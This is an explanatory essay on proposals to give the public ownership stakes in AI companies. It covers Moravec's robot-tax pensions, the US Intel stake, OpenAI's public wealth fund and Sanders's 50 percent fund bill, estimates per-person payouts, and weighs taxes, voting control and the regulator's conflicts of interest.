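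Moravec described two remedies. In the early 1980s James Albus, who led automation research at the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested giving all citizens shares in trusts that owned automated industries. People who squandered their shares could work for others, though that would be little help if machines did nearly all the work. Moravec himself proposed expanding Social Security, the US public pension system. The government would tax the robot companies, pay the money out as pensions and gradually lower the retirement age to zero.

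Only humans would vote, so they would set the taxes. Programmers would build company law into the software that ran each company, so that the software would reject illegal plans. If a company broke the law anyway, the other companies would stop dealing with it or use force against it. Antitrust rules would split up any company that grew too large.

The plan assumes a very powerful state. Officials would have to check and correct software far more intelligent than themselves. US officials today have no clear legal right even to inspect a training run. Officials would also have to buy force from some companies to use against others, which would fail if the companies acted together. Moravec expected the companies to understand human psychology well enough to steer their customers as adults steer toddlers. The companies could use the same skill to influence how people voted on corporate taxes.

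Yet the state in Moravec's account is also weak, because a company could move to avoid its taxes. He expected poorer countries to attract companies with lower rates, and communities that taxed too heavily to lose their income. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived in Elon University's predictions database, Charles Platt told him that the system seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws that controlled them.

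His best real examples were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had shared their oil wealth with their citizens while foreigners did much of the work. But an oil field can't move to a country with lower taxes. These monarchies also show that citizens can receive a generous income from an industry without much say in running it.

### The shares Washington already owns

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). It committed $8.9 billion for the stake. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion of this came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors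 on most matters.

By June 2026 the stake was worth about $50 billion, according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. That is about $147 for each American, but Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so to get cash from the stake the government would have to sell shares or wait for dividends to resume. One very successful investment is also weak evidence of how the next will perform.

The administration has made similar deals with other companies without asking Congress. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 deals, of which the government had closed 15, partly closed 4, and announced but not completed 22. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its total from Cato, so it includes the unfinished deals. The Senate's defense bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical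 minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

No leading AI developer had given the government shares by early December 2026. Trump said in November that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, but announced no plan.

### What OpenAI has proposed

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that suggested a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in the growth AI creates. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the fund would invest in both frontier developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households.

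A more specific idea emerged in July from Sam Altman, who wanted each leading AI company to give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. White House officials had been discussing a donation of OpenAI shares with him for more than a year but disagreed about what to do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

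Neither idea had gone beyond discussion by December. No legal mechanism existed for giving the public these shares (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). The Intel deal is a poor model because Intel was waiting for government grants and could trade shares for them, whereas OpenAI would be giving its shares away.

### Sanders's 50 percent

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced in June 2026, would go much further. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue would pay a one-time tax, in shares, equal to half their equity. A company with other businesses would first have to separate its AI business so that the tax fell only on that part, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

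The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes a fund run by seven commissioners. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Each year the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value, partly to individuals and partly for health care, education and housing. It could not sell its shares or bail out an AI company.

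Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. The taxed businesses would have to be worth $14 trillion, so he presumably counts the AI businesses of companies such as Google and Microsoft. His office argues in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that had come to rely on the payment would still lose income.

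The payout is also a problem because the fund could not sell shares and would have to rely on dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of the same class. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $2 trillion when trading opened in November, a figure that apparently includes stock options. To pay the fund 5 percent of the value of its holding each year, Anthropic would have to pay all its shareholders a total of about $100 billion a year. That is about three times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and it made an operating loss in the third quarter. Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

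The bill had not passed by December, and it will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it with Democratic majorities in both chambers, but it would still face the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a possible veto. Trump likes the idea of public stakes but has not endorsed taking half.

### What each person would receive

OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its March funding round. Five percent of that is $42.6 billion, according to a CNBC estimate quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). In November, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, less than the $1.5 trillion it had sought (Habertürk, *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu*, 2026). Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion at its opening share price of $111.50, but its shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO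 price*, 2026). An earlier column in the South African Daily Maverick put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at almost $4 trillion.

The table divides each stake equally among 340 million US residents. It assumes that the fund pays out 4 percent a year, which a successful fund might sustain without shrinking.

| Public stake | Total value | Per resident | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
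| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic at $3.25 trillion | $162.5 billion | $478 | $19 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic at $3.25 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $4,780 | $191 |
| 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at $4 trillion | $2 trillion | $5,900 | $235 |
| Sanders's estimate of his fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 |

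At the 5 percent payout in his bill, Sanders's fund would provide about $1,030 per person, roughly what Alaska paid each eligible resident from its oil fund in 2025. The 5 percent stakes would provide each person with barely enough for a lunch. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times. A 5 percent public stake would be worth half as much, nearly $75 billion, shared among the whole country.

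None of these payments is enough to live on. The federal poverty line for a person living alone is about $16,000 a year. To pay every resident that much by distributing 4 percent of its value each year, a fund would need $136 trillion. If it owned half of the three companies, they would have to be worth $272 trillion, which is 68 times their combined value in the table and more than eight times what the US economy produces in a year. They would reach that value in about 23 years if they grew 20 percent a year. If the fund owned only 5 percent, they would need to grow 680-fold, which would take about 36 years at the same rate. Families can live on less per person, but even half the payment would require the companies to grow 34-fold if the fund owned half of them.

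Profits would also have to grow. For the fund to pay out $5.4 trillion a year, the companies would have to distribute about $10.9 trillion to all their shareholders. American employers now pay roughly $15 trillion in wages and benefits, so the public could live on the dividend only if AI companies collected a sum comparable to most of today's pay. That might happen if machines replaced most workers, and the dividend would then grow as people came to need it.

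But competition between AI developers could push prices down until most of the gains went to their customers, or to the owners of chip factories and land. A fund that held only developers' shares would then pay very little, even if most people had lost their jobs. OpenAI's version would reduce this risk by also investing in companies that use AI, and Moravec's taxes would fall on every automated company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, invests in thousands of listed companies and owns no more than 10 percent of any of them.

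### Shares or taxes

Governments already take a share of company profits through taxes. If a developer makes $100 of taxable profit, the federal government takes $21 and leaves $79 for the shareholders. A 5 percent stake would bring in at most another $4. Increasing the tax rate from 21 to 25 percent would raise about the same amount without the need to set up a fund or decide who votes its shares.

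Dario Amodei suggested in June that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a levy on AI companies to support displaced workers. Taxes can start small and rise as more people lose work.

A fast-growing developer may spend everything it earns on computing and pay little profit tax for years, while its shares become very valuable. The public would gain from that increase only if it owned some of the shares. A later government would also find it harder to take away shares in a person's own account than a yearly payment, which matters if people can no longer bargain by withholding their work. But some people would sell early, and Albus's fallback for them, working for others, might no longer exist.

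### Dividends, votes and board seats

A non-voting share can pay the same dividend as a voting one, so the public could receive income from AI companies without controlling them. Voting shares let their owner help choose directors and approve or reject mergers. With 5 percent of the votes, the government would lose whenever the other large shareholders disagreed with it. With half, it could block any decision that required a majority, and it would usually win on other decisions, since many small shareholders don't vote. But half the shares may not carry half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares.

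Sanders said that public control of voting shares would let people prevent AI developments that would harm them, and that the fund's board could work to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. Newsday (2026) reported that the commission would also use its votes to push for policies that help the public. Before he introduced the bill, Sanders also planned to give the government equal representation on each company's board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.

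Board seats would give a government information as well as votes. Directors can question the chief executive about a risky training run before it begins, whereas officials have often learned of problems only after an accident. But directors cannot always enforce their decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and he returned within days. Directors also owe legal duties to the company, so a government director who blocked profitable layoffs might be sued. The risk of a lawsuit is smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

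A commission with half the votes at every large developer could slow the whole industry at once, a power no American official clearly has now. That would appeal to people who think AI is advancing too fast. But it would also give seven people influence over companies that now compete, and a president who filled the commission with loyalists could use that influence. The list from Congress would make it harder to appoint loyalists, but it would be a weak safeguard if the president could dismiss commissioners at will.

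A government can also influence a company without owning a stake in it. The government owned no stake in Nvidia when the company's board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive in November over alleged misconduct. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after the White House had pressed for his return.

### Has nationalization already begun?

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalization usually starts with shares, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls, control over computing power and national-security vetoes, rather than with a government seizing a company. By that definition, Kalash says, the nationalization of AI has already begun. He mentions that India's government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support, including computing power.

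Kalash is right that governments have become much more involved, but this trend supports him better than the present situation does. His definition is so broad that it would cover Boeing and most of the nuclear power industry, which have depended on the state for decades and still belong to private shareholders. In the United States, the government can restrict who uses a model, but private owners still appoint the managers and keep the profits.

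He also says companies might welcome a public stake because giving up 1, 2 or 5 percent could be cheaper than strict regulation or an antitrust case, and could serve as "political insurance". *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI made its 5 percent proposal to reduce political pressure in Washington. Techdirt's Mike Masnick describes such an arrangement more harshly, as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies.

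### When the shareholder is also the regulator

A government that owns part of an AI developer, buys its products and regulates it may be reluctant to enforce a rule that would lower the value of its shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares such a government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks who would get a Pentagon contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price.

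Suppose a safety rule would reduce a developer's value by $100 billion. A government that owned 5 percent of the developer would lose $5 billion, less than a thousandth of what it spends in a year, so the money alone should not change its decision. If it owned 50 percent, it would lose $50 billion. If the fund also sent every household a yearly payment, voters would notice the smaller payment and might oppose the rule too. Moravec expected voters' main job to be protecting their retirement benefits, which would give them the same conflict of interest as their government.

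The danger can arise without ownership. The US government's cut of some AI chip sales to China, for example, gives it a financial reason to permit sales that it restricts on security grounds. Governments also collect tax from every company they regulate, but a general tax, unlike a stake in only a few companies, gives officials little reason to favor one company over its competitors.

Kalash proposes that a separate fund hold the shares, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial role. The companies would get no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law, no preference in government contracts and no promise of a rescue. These rules would remove much of the conflict of interest if governments kept to them, but they would also remove most of the control that Sanders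 wants, so a government has to decide whether avoiding the conflict or having control matters more.

A government with a stake in AI companies would find it especially hard to keep a promise not to rescue them. Letting a large developer fail would wipe out public as well as private investment, and the government might also be one of the developer's largest customers.

### People in other countries

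Like some supporters of full nationalization, Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because developers trained their models on humanity's work. But much of that work came from people outside the United States, and an American fund would pay them nothing. If half of the $4 trillion belonged to everyone in the world, each person's share would be worth about $244 and pay about $10 a year.

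The economist Kenneth Rogoff, whom Dolan cites, warns that countries with no place in the AI supply chain could face mass job losses without the tax revenue to respond. Their governments could tax the sale of AI services to their citizens, as several European countries already tax digital services, though the United States has threatened tariffs in response to those taxes. They could also buy shares in AI companies, as Abu Dhabi has done. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, but a poor country would have to find the money to invest before its workers lost their jobs.
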